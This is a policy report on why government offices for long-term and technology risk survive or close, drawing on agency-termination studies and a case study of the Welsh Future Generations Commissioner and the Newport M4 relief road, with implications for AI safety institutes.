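# Government offices for long-term technology risk: why they last or fail, and how to design one for AI

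## What these offices are and why governments create them

A dedicated office is a staffed public body whose main task is one long-term or cross-cutting concern. A concern is cross-cutting when it depends on many departments but none of them is responsible for it. For example, schools, town planners and food regulators all affect childhood obesity, and the health service pays for the results years later, but no single minister answers for it. Since the 1970s governments have created dedicated offices for the side effects of new technology, for the interests of people not yet born and, since 2023, for the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these offices changed what governments did. Governments shut others, and a few still exist and have a legal mandate but do little.

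Four types of office have enough of a record to compare. Guardians of future generations are independent public bodies that represent future people in today's decisions, as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has done since 2016. Technology ministries put policy on science, digital services and new technology under one minister. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created in 2023, is an example. Technology advisers to parliaments provide legislators with expert studies of a technology's likely effects, a practice called technology assessment. The US Congress founded its Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose in 1972. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain opened one in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute, but the older term is still a convenient name for the whole group.

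These offices differ widely in what their staff can do. A technology minister has a budget and a place in government, while a guardian mostly advises and criticises. Staff at an AI safety institute run experiments on AI models. The Office of Technology Assessment could not run such experiments because its founding law, the U.S. Congress's *Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, barred it from operating laboratories or test facilities.

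### Why elected governments neglect the long term

Democratic myopia is the tendency of elected governments to favour near-term gains over long-term ones. A floodgate in the Japanese coastal village of Fudai is an example of the kind of investment they tend to refuse. The plan was for a gate about 10 metres high, but the mayor, Kotaku Wamura, demanded 15.5 metres and got it built despite objections, according to Iwate Prefecture's *Combining hard and soft countermeasures*. Construction took a dozen years and cost more than $30 million in 2011 money, The Spokesman-Review reported, for a village of 3,000 people. Workers finished the gate in 1984. When the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the coast around it, Fudai lost no homes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *A visionary mayor saved town in Japan* (2011). Wamura had died by then, and the taxpayers of the 1970s and 1980s had paid for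 a benefit that arrived 27 years after the work ended.

Following an earlier survey by Michael MacKenzie, the political scientist Michael Rose lists four sources of democratic myopia in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (2024): voters discount the future, politicians need visible results before the next election, organised interests with short horizons lobby for policies that favour the present, and people not yet born cannot vote.

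The evidence on whether voters value prevention is mixed. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), for years the standard reference, compared American disaster spending with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. But voters can reward only what they have heard about. Relief spending follows a disaster that is already in the news, while a reinforced levee usually gets no coverage. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short therefore asked people directly, in two national surveys, for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). According to Georgia Tech's summary of the work, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, and a majority still wanted more prevention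 when it meant a trade-off such as higher taxes. The sample was not random, and respondents faced no consequences for their answers. The results get some support from ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed about as often as other ballot measures. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

Voters give less weight to benefits that arrive late, apparently for sensible reasons. In an experiment reported in *Public opinion and the timing of policy consequences*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found little sign of plain impatience. People doubted that the policy would work as promised and that later governments would stick to it. If that is right, an office that makes a long-term promise more believable could win public support that the promise alone would not. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard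 and Patty (2019) use a formal model to show how doubt can also do serious harm. The voters in the model are fully rational but cannot observe what motivates a politician. They are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates.

The argument about politicians' incentives is stronger, because it holds even if voters are patient. In *Future Publics*, MacKenzie (2013) imagines a government that can afford only one of two plans, an economic stimulus or an improvement in schools. The plans cost about the same, are equally sound and have equal public support, but the stimulus brings benefits within a four-year term, while the schools plan brings them over 15 to 30 years. The government has more reason to choose the stimulus, because before the election it could point to results rather than only to money spent. If it chose the schools plan, a rival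 might be in office when the benefits appeared and might take the credit. Worse, a later government might cancel the policy before it had done any good, which is a constant danger for a carbon tax.

Wamura escaped much of this pressure by winning ten terms as mayor. Few politicians can count on that, and Rose cites research which found that governments impose costs now for later benefits only when they are electorally secure. This is one argument for a dedicated office, whose staff can keep working on a problem across several elections because their jobs do not depend on winning them.

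Organised interests push in the same direction when their members would lose soon and gain late, if at all. The fourth source, the absence of future people, is narrower than it sounds. As MacKenzie points out, it matters for questions between generations that never overlap. Pensions and school spending are also long-term questions, but most of the people they affect are already alive.

Ordinary administration makes all of this worse. Most people agree that prevention is cheaper, but the money for it comes out of this year's budget and the savings appear in somebody else's. Emerging Europe's *Who speaks for tomorrow?* gives the example of Wales, where the health service now takes 49% of the government's budget, up from 34% before 1999. Very little of that money goes to early-years programmes or other work that would reduce illness a generation later.

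MacKenzie does not conclude that governments need special offices for the future. He thinks democracies are not inherently short-sighted, and that referendums, citizens' initiatives and randomly selected citizens' panels can help them take a longer view without such offices. This is a serious alternative when the obstacle is public opinion, but it is less convincing when the problem is a lack of continuous expert attention, as with a technology that changes every few months, because a citizens' panel disbands once it has finished.

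### Why rare catastrophes are a harder case

Preventing a catastrophe usually leaves no visible evidence. Fudai's floodgate was an exception, because anyone who visited in 2011 could see the wreckage on its seaward side and the intact village behind it. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg. It also describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer as an exaggerated scare. That disaster was averted partly because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

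Wamura also had the advantage of having lived through two tsunamis. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) contrasts familiar collective problems such as overfishing, where societies can learn from repeated harm, with catastrophes so rare that nobody has experience to learn from. Flood victims form associations and write to their representatives, but no such group exists for a disaster that has not yet happened to anyone.

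Catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control, has both of these features. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh observes that the benefits of reducing such risks are delayed and diffuse, while the costs are immediate and concentrated. For example, a rule that delays the release of a powerful model costs a few identifiable firms a sum they can calculate, so they have reason to object. The people it protects are spread over the whole world and mostly unaware of it. Because the benefits are shared so widely, each country is also tempted to leave the expense to others, a difficulty that Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) raise for global catastrophes in general in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*.

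Nobody can look up the size of the risk in a table, either. Leigh puts the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300, a figure good enough to plan a fire service. For AI he has to rely on opinion. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Critics will always be able to say that an office working on such a risk is guarding against nothing.

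An AI office is in one respect easier to justify than guardians for future generations, who have had to defend the idea of representing people who do not exist. If the danger from AI could arrive within the lifetimes of today's voters, the office can argue for acting on their behalf alone. Leigh cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which, on some assumptions, spending 1% of national income a year on reducing AI's existential risk is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. The office would probably be unwise to rest its case on the interests of the unborn when it doesn't need to.

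### Why governments create the offices anyway

The philosopher Michael Kates argued that strong guardians are infeasible because short-sighted politicians will not create a body strong enough to threaten their own short-term focus. He called this the bootstrap objection. Rose tested it on eight guardians and found three with strong designs, in Hungary, Israel and Wales. The two strongest, the Hungarian and the Israeli, began under weak growth and above-average unemployment, when governments should have been least willing to create them. The objection therefore fails as a general rule, but three is a small number, and nobody has counted the proposals that never got out of committee.

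Founders had different reasons for creating these offices. The US Congress said in the 1972 act that neither federal agencies nor its own existing arrangements could give it independent information about new technology, so it wanted its own experts. In Israel, a single member of parliament argued for a commissioner, and a parliamentary document acknowledged that politicians sometimes leave a problem for "another government or another Knesset". Campaigners and politicians together pushed for the guardians in Hungary, Wales and Canada.

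Rose also considers the possibility that a government may found a weak office so that it can be seen to act while it carries on as before. He calls such bodies "democratic bells and whistles". Weak powers alone do not prove that motive, since ministers sometimes listen to an office they could safely ignore. But a founder who wants only the appearance of action can get it easily by creating a weak office.

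### Three types of body for future generations

In *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, Rose (2024) searched the countries that the research group Freedom House rates as free for government bodies tasked with bringing future people's interests into decisions across policy areas. He counted only bodies with staff and regular access to government or parliament, and found 25 in 17 countries. Sixteen of the 25 still existed. He sorted the bodies by who may be a member.

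Members of an independent guardian are experts who usually may not hold political office while serving. For example, ministers appointed the first Welsh commissioner, Sophie Howe, for a single seven-year term, and she advised and monitored public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions.

An advisory or coordinating body is part of the political system, and its members normally have another job there. Finland's Committee for the Future, founded in 1993, consists of 17 members of parliament, with the parties represented in proportion to their seats. It examines the effects of technology and debates possible futures 20 to 50 years ahead.

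A stakeholder council brings together representatives of organised groups. The Belgian Federal Council for Sustainable Development has 24 voting members, including six from employers' associations, six from trade unions and two from youth organisations. In 2022 it issued 15 recommendations on subjects such as pesticides and an index of how easily products can be repaired.

Each design addresses a different part of the problem. A guardian takes the work away from politicians who face re-election. The Finnish committee leaves the work with politicians and tries to change how they think. The Belgian council gives organised interests a seat in the hope that they will negotiate over long-term policy instead of lobbying against it.

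The government must also give reasons if it rejects the Belgian council's advice. This requirement is a form of hard power, meaning a power that cannot be ignored. Other forms include a delaying veto and a right to sue. Rose found hard power in only four of the 25 bodies. A duty to respond is a legal obligation to answer an office's advice publicly, usually by a deadline. How well any such power lasts depends partly on legal entrenchment, which is how hard it is to change the office's legal basis. Entrenchment ranges from no legal basis, through regulation and statute, to the constitution.

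### Survival and influence

An office has formal survival if it still exists in law or on the organisation chart. It has working survival if it still has a head, staff, money and output. It has influence if a decision differs from what it would have been without the office.

Formal survival, formal power and influence do not always go together. The French and Israeli guardians existed only formally for years after their posts fell vacant. Finland's committee has almost no formal power over legislation, yet Jones and colleagues report that the government has tended to adopt the committee's responses to official reports on the future. Israel's commissioner could delay bills, but parliament never appointed a second one. Anyone designing an office for AI has to explain why some offices with modest powers gain influence and keep it, while governments close or ignore others with greater formal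 powers.

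## How often government offices are closed, and what counts as closure

Many political scientists used to believe that a government agency, once founded, would last almost forever. The best-known study, Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only about 15% of the 1923 agencies no longer existed. Kaufman concluded that agencies were durable but not immortal. Some readers, including Reason's reviewer in *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, thought he had concluded that they were immortal.

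Kaufman's method made agencies look less likely to close than they were. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 was on neither of his lists, so he did not count its closure. He also covered only agencies inside the executive departments, and many of those did core work that governments rarely give up. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) note in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that Kaufman admitted his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity".

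In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002), David Lewis avoided the problem by following agencies from their creation. He used the US Government Manual, an official directory with an appendix of defunct agencies, to trace 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had closed. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis's article gives 62%.

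Other researchers have since followed whole groups of public bodies in the same way. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed Lewis's data without the agencies that were designed to be temporary. Boin and colleagues checked which of 63 bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, the start of the New Deal, still existed in 2007. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, tracked 723 British arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that ministers do not run directly. All these studies use survival models, which estimate how each feature of an agency changes its risk of closing and allow for agencies that were still open when the data ended.

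| Study | Bodies | Closed | Closures per 100 agency-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 426 US agencies, created 1946–97 | 251 (59%) | 3.8 |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of the same agencies | 227 (57%) | 3.6 |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 US New Deal bodies, created 1933–36 | 47 (75%) | 2.5 |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | 420 (58%) | 7.4 |

An agency-year is one agency living for one year, and the last column divides each study's closures by its total of agency-years.

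### The yearly risk of closure

The share of bodies closed is a poor measure on its own, because it grows with the length of the study. The New Deal bodies had the largest share closed only because Boin and colleagues followed them for more than 70 years. Their yearly risk of closure was the lowest in the table. The British bodies and Lewis's American agencies had almost equal shares closed, but the British ones closed about twice as fast.

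Researchers use the hazard rate, the chance that an office closes in a given year if it has survived until then. The chance of lasting n years is the product of the chances of surviving each one, or (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ), where h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on.

Suppose an office faces a 5% risk of closure in each of eight ordinary years and a 20% risk in each of two years after a change of government. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95⁸ × 0.8², or about 42%. With ten ordinary years, the chance would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a legal protection halved the risk in every year of the original example, the chance would be 0.975⁸ × 0.9², or about 66%. The 5% lies between the American and British averages. The 20% is high but not absurd, since Lewis found that an agency's risk more than tripled when control of both the presidency and Congress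 passed from one party to the other.

The risk of closure also changes with an agency's age, which an average doesn't show. Almost a third of the New Deal bodies lasted five years or less, and almost a third lasted at least fifty. Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk starts low, rises for some years and then falls. This contradicts an older theory that agencies are most vulnerable at birth and become safer as they win allies. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians know little about a new agency, learn about it mainly from rare public failures, and hesitate to act because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo.

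It is less certain when the risk of closure peaks. The study puts the peak at year five in one passage and year twelve in another, and its least restrictive model cannot distinguish the risk in year two from that in year five. If the pattern holds outside the United States, the AI safety institutes founded in 2023 are now in or approaching the years when closure is most likely.

### Changes of party and of minister

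In the American data, a change of party is one of the largest dangers to an agency. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. If the base risk is 5% a year, this raises it to a little over 8%, which would cut the chance of surviving eight years from about 66% to about 50%.

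Greasley and Hanretty expected an even larger effect in Britain, where a new government usually controls parliament and can abolish any body it wants to. They measured the ideological distance between the government that founded each body and the government of the day, and found that it had almost no effect on closures. Right-wing governments did close more bodies, at least when public debt was not very high, but they did not single out those their opponents had created. Each party may spare the other's bodies because it expects to lose power again some day. Or the bodies may adjust to a new government just enough to avoid trouble, which would be worrying for an office meant to be independent.

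*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues) covers a different British group, the executive agencies that carried out departments' practical work between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. The two British results are compatible if the threat of closure comes from individual ministers who want to distinguish themselves, because a minister's predecessor often belongs to the same party.

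Of the New Deal bodies that closed, 83% did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, the same party that had founded them. Some had finished their work, such as organisations for poverty relief, which lasted eight years on average. Still, a founder who plans only for an opposition victory overlooks the risk of a reshuffle within their own party.

### Independence, law and performance

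Lewis went back to the American data in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) to find out which protections work. He estimates that agencies exempt from the White House's normal budget review had close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, against 20% for the rest. Requiring the leadership to include members of both parties more than doubled the chance. Fixed terms for agency heads had the weakest effect he found, raising the chance from about 25% to about 35%. Putting a commission in charge instead of a single administrator shortened an agency's life, unless the commission also had fixed terms and party balance.

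These figures describe independence from the president. Lewis thinks this independence protects an agency because one that the president cannot steer stays closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it. It does not protect an agency that Congress itself wants to close. The Office of Technology Assessment was among the exempt agencies because it belonged to the legislative branch, and Congress stopped its funding. In a parliamentary system, the government normally commands a majority in parliament, so an office has less chance of relying on either the government or parliament for protection from the other.

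Independence can make a new office more vulnerable to closure at first. Among the New Deal bodies, those outside any existing department faced a higher risk for about their first five and a half years and a lower risk afterwards. The exact turning point is uncertain with only 63 bodies, but the higher early risk makes sense because a new independent office has no parent department to defend it. Independence can also provoke the next government. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces every agency in Sweden's executive from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to undo the insulation that earlier governments gave them.

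An office's risk of closure also depends on what it does. In Britain, executive bodies and departments without a minister faced about half the yearly risk of advisory bodies. Regulators faced about half the risk of bodies that represent users or interest groups. Greasley and Hanretty argue that abolishing a regulator makes investors doubt the government's promise of stable rules. Few people outside government would change their plans because an advisory committee had been abolished. James and colleagues report that executive agencies with their own income were somewhat safer than those that depended on budget allocations.

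There is fairly strong evidence that US agencies last longer when they are created by law. Lewis found that these agencies were about half as likely to close in a given year as those that a president or department had set up by order. This is partly because a president can cancel an order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. Boin and colleagues found no significant effect among New Deal bodies, although those created by law lasted 37 years on average and the others 23. Their sample was small and could easily have missed a real difference. Greasley and Hanretty did not test the effect of statute separately.

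This evidence doesn't prove that the law itself keeps an office alive. Offices created by law probably had wide support already, and that support would help them survive anyway. Lewis adjusts for the type of agency and for whether one party controlled the whole government when the agency was founded, but no statistic fully measures how many people wanted the agency to exist.

James and colleagues found no link between an agency's performance against its targets and its risk of closure, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. According to Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*, the Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that ministers had recently scrapped British public bodies, including the Audit Commission and Public Health England, without properly understanding what those bodies did.

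Governments usually justify closures as a way to save money, but the savings are doubtful. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were less likely to be closed when the budget deficit was large, perhaps because a closure brings immediate costs such as severance pay while the programmes continue elsewhere. British evidence, by contrast, suggests that heavy public debt generally raises the risk of closure. When the minister Pat McFadden asked British departments to justify every public body, Gill replied in *Not another bonfire of the quangos…* that earlier efforts to cut their number had saved little.

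### Why a count of closures misleads

All these figures count closures of organisations, but the work often continues elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it moved the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. In 2003 the British government dissolved the Apple and Pear Research Council and added apples and pears to the remit of the Horticultural Development Council. Officials described this as a merger, but Greasley and Hanretty record the first council as closed and the second as surviving.

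The Institute for Government's *Abolishing public bodies* (2023) found that when British governments closed executive agencies between 2010 and 2022, they generally merged them into their parent departments. They more often combined other public bodies with one another or abolished their functions.

Mergers can do harm. Greasley and Hanretty deliberately count them as closures, because a new organisation has to earn its reputation again. When Ofcom, the British communications regulator, replaced the Independent Television Commission and four other regulators in 2003, broadcasters could no longer assume that the regulator would behave as before, even where the formal policy stayed the same. A small office for long-term risk would probably lose more in a merger, since the department that absorbs it can move its staff to whatever seems urgent that month.

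It is harder to classify an agency that has been renamed. Lewis did not count a renamed agency as closed unless its location and functions had also changed. By that rule, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would still count as open. Greasley and Hanretty would be more wary of treating it as the same body, because they think a new name alone can erase the beliefs people held about the old one.

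Counts can also make the opposite error and include offices that have stopped working, as Israel's guardian had during its long vacancy. The act that founded the Office of Technology Assessment is still law, though the office has had no money since the 1990s. A researcher who relied only on statutes would count it as open, but Lewis sensibly counts it as closed.

Carpenter and Lewis accept that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead" before any formal closure. They leave such cases out because they consider them rare and because formal closure often follows. That is reasonable for agencies large enough to appear in the US Government Manual, but less convincing for a guardian with a handful of staff, where one unfilled post can stop its work.

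Lewis's American sample also excluded research institutions, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and bodies that only gave advice. Most guardians would therefore fall outside his data, and an AI safety institute that mainly ran experiments might too.

British experience is a closer guide for advisory offices. Civil Service World reports that the number of advisory public bodies fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 in 2022, an average net loss of about an eighth of the remaining bodies each year, though mergers and reclassification may account for some of it. Rose's list of bodies for future generations is closer still in subject. Nine of the 25 no longer existed, but the list is too short to support an estimate of yearly risk.

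### Signs that an office has stopped working

Anyone judging an existing office needs signs that can appear before a formal closure, or without one. An outsider can check most of those listed below in annual reports, staff figures and organisation charts. These signs follow from the definition of working survival, but the survival studies did not test them as predictors.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Reason to worry |
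|---|---|---|
| No permanent head | A gap between two terms while recruitment is under way | The gap outlasts the previous recruitment, or nobody has advertised the post |
| Missed reports | An election period, or a single delay | A second report fails to appear, or a legal deadline passes without comment |
| Falling staff | A hiring freeze across the whole department | The office shrinks faster than its neighbours, or its specialists leave first |
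| Loss of direct access to ministers | A reorganisation that changes reporting lines for many units | Ministers announce policy in the office's field without asking its advice |
| Narrowed remit | Another body takes over a task and has the staff to do it | The office loses the work that brought it into conflict with ministers or industry |

Falling staff numbers and a single missed report are the easiest signs of closure to excuse, because they often occur in healthy offices. A long vacancy at the top is the hardest to excuse, because appointing a head takes few resources and whoever holds the power of appointment can start at any time. Loss of access to ministers is serious but difficult to see from outside, since ministers seldom disclose whom they have stopped meeting.

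Judging a narrowed remit depends on knowing which duties the office lost, which a table of closures doesn't show. Such a table would count Britain's Food Standards Agency as a survivor throughout. An earlier government had founded the agency to restore public confidence after a series of food scares, and after the 2010 election the government considered abolishing it. The agency kept responsibility for food safety but lost food labelling, where it had argued against retailers' interests, and the job of checking that food is what it is sold as. Both the National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee later linked these changes to the scandal over horse meat in ready meals sold as beef, although the narrower remit could have looked like a sensible focus on safety.

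A record of such offices should give two end dates for each: the last year it had a permanent head and published work, and the year its legal basis ended.

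## Testing whether an office changes decisions: the Welsh commissioner

The office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales is still operating and doing its job ten years after it opened. Its influence is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what Welsh ministers would have done without it. But the public record is good enough to test claims of influence one decision at a time.

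### What the Act requires

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals for Wales: to become prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), the Act applies to 55 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, councils and health boards. Each body must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to the goals, take steps to meet those objectives and report on progress. It must work towards all seven goals, including those outside its usual business.

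The Act also sets out five ways of working. A body must balance long-term needs against short-term ones, try to prevent problems, consider how its objectives affect other goals and other bodies, collaborate, and involve the people concerned.

Suppose a council wants to build a bypass. It should ask how people will travel in 30 years, whether better buses would ease the congestion, and what the road would do to the health board's plans for cleaner air. It should also talk to residents and neighbouring councils before it chooses. If it does all this and still prefers the bypass, it can build it, because its duties govern how it decides and leave the decision open. The legal scholar Caer Smyth made this point in evidence to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), an inquiry by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, though Smyth thought that courts might enforce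 some of the duties.

The First Minister, who heads the Welsh Government, appoints the commissioner. Derek Walker has held the post since 2023 and will serve until 2030. Most of the work is advice, research, training and persuasion. The commissioner's strongest power is a formal investigation under section 20 of the Act. Public bodies must take part, supply evidence and respond to recommendations, but they do not have to carry them out. The commissioner cannot veto or delay a decision and has no express power to take a public body to court. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, used section 20 twice in seven years. Walker announced a section 20 review of energy policy in July 2026 (Business News Wales, *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet*, 2026).

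The economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd committee in June 2025 that the office received £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. That is about £1 for every £19,000. An office this small can follow only a few decisions closely, so the fairest test of its influence is a decision it chose to fight.

### The motorway that Wales did not build

The Brynglas Tunnels at Newport carry more than 75,000 vehicles a day on the M4 motorway, although engineers designed them for 30,000. The Welsh Government proposed the Black Route, 14 miles of six-lane motorway south of the city. A public inquiry sat for 83 days, according to Peters in *Plaid rules out Newport M4 relief road as minister promises ‘balanced package’*. The inspector recommended building the road. Howe opposed the road. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019.

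Senedd Research's *‘A network of alternatives’ to the M4 relief road?* records that Drakeford named cost and environmental impact as the major factors in his decision. The road's estimated price was £1.6 billion, and its route crossed the Gwent Levels, a low-lying wetland. Without a commissioner, the cost and the route would have been the same, and environmental groups would still have objected, so Drakeford might have made the decision the commissioner wanted anyway.

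Drakeford's reasons do not rule out the commissioner's influence, either. The inspector had also considered the costs and the wetland, but had reached the opposite conclusion. Drakeford weighed them differently, perhaps because of Howe's argument, the Act itself, worry about the budget or his own convictions.

The Act and the office need separate tests, because ministers would have had the same legal duties even if the commissioner's post had been empty. NEF Consulting's *Alternative transport options for South Wales* (2018) examined how far the official appraisal had taken future generations into account, and how the Black Route and a public transport alternative would have fared under criteria drawn from the Act. A study of this kind can establish that the Act favoured a different choice, but not that the First Minister made the choice for that reason.

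Better evidence would come from inside the government. If officials' advice to Drakeford changed after Howe intervened, or if the final decision relied on an argument that only Howe had made, there would be a strong case that she influenced it. Testimony from officials who had wanted the road would also be more convincing than testimony from the commissioner's office. On the public evidence, Howe was one of several opponents of the road, and she may have changed the outcome of a close decision or made no difference.

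After the cancellation, an expert commission looked for alternatives. Its early proposals were for the existing road, such as average speed controls and better lane guidance. Its final report in November 2020 recommended new railway stations, reliable buses and cycling routes. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Response to M4 report findings* (2020) called these "exactly the sort of vision" that the Act set out. This is weak evidence of influence, because the Act's seven goals are broad enough to fit many transport plans, and experts asked for alternatives to a motorway are likely to suggest trains and buses anyway.

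### The 2026 decisions

The road became an issue again in the 2026 Senedd election. Reform UK and the Conservatives wanted to build it. Rhun ap Iorwerth, leader of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, said in a television debate that he supported a new road near the tunnels but preferred a cheaper scheme than the Black Route. Plaid then formed the government. In June its deputy transport minister, Mark Hooper, ruled out the Black Route, citing the protection of the Gwent Levels as a key reason, according to Thomas in *Gridlock fears after minister takes M4 relief road ‘off the table’*. Hooper promised to consider all other road options.

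The government had again reached the conclusion the commissioner wanted on the Black Route. But Plaid had declined to support a Conservative motion for a Newport bypass the year before, so the party's existing position is enough to explain the June decision. The commissioner might have helped to form that position years earlier, but showing this would require party papers or interviews from that time.

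Hooper had promised to return with a plan in the autumn. On the morning of 6 October, Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" and pointed to the summer's extreme heat and wildfires (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). The first report of the government's decision, Nation.Cymru's *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study* (2026), appeared about five hours later.

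Ministers had decided on an 18-month study of "roads-based" options. *In search of the least best solution* (Ames, 2026), a blog post that quotes the BBC and the government, gives the most detailed account. The study could consider wider tunnels or a new motorway. The Black Route was still ruled out, but the BBC understood that another route south of Newport was possible. Over the next five years the government would also improve junctions, maintain the existing road and invest in rail and buses.

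A government does not put together a package like this in five hours, so Walker's public warning almost certainly came too late to change it. Private advice might have come earlier, and the section on ministerial meetings in the office's annual report would be a good place to start looking for it. The warning could still affect the study, and the test is whether the study's terms or shortlist include anything the commissioner asked for.

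One detail suggests that the Act had little effect on which options ministers considered. The engineering firm Arup had reviewed the problem for the government but excluded tolls and other road charges because the government was not pursuing them. Ames, who opposes new roads, calls this reasoning circular. Charging drivers at busy times is an obvious way to prevent congestion, and a government that took the Act's prevention principle seriously would have examined it, even if it then rejected it as unfair or unpopular.

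Labour, the party that had cancelled the road, also changed its mind. Its Welsh leader, Ken Skates, called in October for work to start on an amended version of the original route (Ames, 2026, *Newport M4 congestion*). Labour then put down a Senedd motion that described the government's plans as "inadequate" (Groves, 2026, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*). Transport campaigners replied that the financial and environmental objections remained (Mansfield, 2026, *Campaigners condemn Labour’s U-turn over M4 relief road*).

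Labour's reversal also makes it more likely that Drakeford's own judgement mattered a great deal in 2019, and less likely that the office had permanently changed how the party thought about roads. By then Labour had a different leader and was in opposition, but the Act was still in force and Wales still had a commissioner. This evidence is only suggestive, because opposition parties have their own reasons to attack a government's transport plan.

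### The office's own claims

The M4 is only one case. In April 2025 Walker published 50 recommendations to public bodies. *Cymru Can* (2026), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' briefing for the new government, describes the results. Fifty public bodies responded, 89% of those the Act covers. By the office's count, they had adopted 22% of the recommendations and accepted another 30%. The table lists four of the briefing's more specific claims alongside other possible explanations.

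| The office's claim | Another possible explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| 27 public bodies back accreditation as Real Living Wage employers, a rise of 38% | Unions or competition for staff pushed them to do it | The date on which each body first planned to apply |
| All 13 local partnership boards are working on climate risk assessments, up from about half | The boards were preparing for a review of their plans expected in 2027 | Board minutes from before April 2025 |
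| 32 bodies have agreed to map their spending on prevention | The Auditor General called for better information on such spending in the same month | The request that each body cites in its own papers |
| 15 councils accept that they need a local food plan | Accepting the need costs nothing | Plans with a budget and a responsible official |

The climate assessments are the most promising of these, because the claim includes a figure from before the report and describes work that someone can inspect. The wage claim is less impressive than the percentage suggests, since a 38% rise to 27 means about seven more bodies.

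The office says many more recommendations have been "accepted in principle", which it takes to mean that public bodies are working on them. The phrase can mean much less. For example, the previous government accepted in principle a recommendation to simplify the partnerships between public bodies, but said reviews would determine whether it accepted the recommendation.

Refusals are at least as informative as acceptances. Walker asked the government to ring-fence money for prevention and increase it over time. The government rejected this outright, saying that it would limit how public bodies managed their own budgets. It was also one of the requests on the list that would have cost the most money and limited ministers' freedom the most. An office may still be useful if the government accepts its requests for charters and assessments but not for changes to the budget, but a simple acceptance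 rate would overstate its influence.

Some of the office's other claims would be easier to test. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future generations don't have a vote* (2026) credits Walker with having "forced a change" in the government's approach to pollution. Someone could test this by comparing drafts of the policy from before and after Walker's advice. By contrast, the office's finding that 86% of people in its stakeholder survey had a positive impression of it measures reputation, and its counts of events and training places measure activity at most.

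### What auditors, politicians and academics found

In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales, who examines how public bodies apply the Act, found that it was changing conversations and influencing long-term planning. The auditor also found that some bodies had barely considered the Act, and that it was not producing the system-wide change its founders intended. The health service in particular still needed to improve, the auditor said.

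The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 after hearing from public bodies, campaigners, academics and nearly 350 citizens. It found good practice in places but slow progress overall. Several witnesses, including Howe, acknowledged that it is hard to prove the Act caused a particular decision. Many of the organisations that praised the commissioner's support also receive it, and many of the campaigners who called for stronger powers would like to use them, so neither group is neutral.

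An uncertain judgement about the office's value for money became firmer when the office repeated it. The committee noted that stakeholders considered the office good value, but also that value for money was difficult to assess. The Auditor General thought it might be impossible to assess for the Act as a whole. In its own briefing, the office said the committee had commented that the commissioner and his team offer "good value for money".

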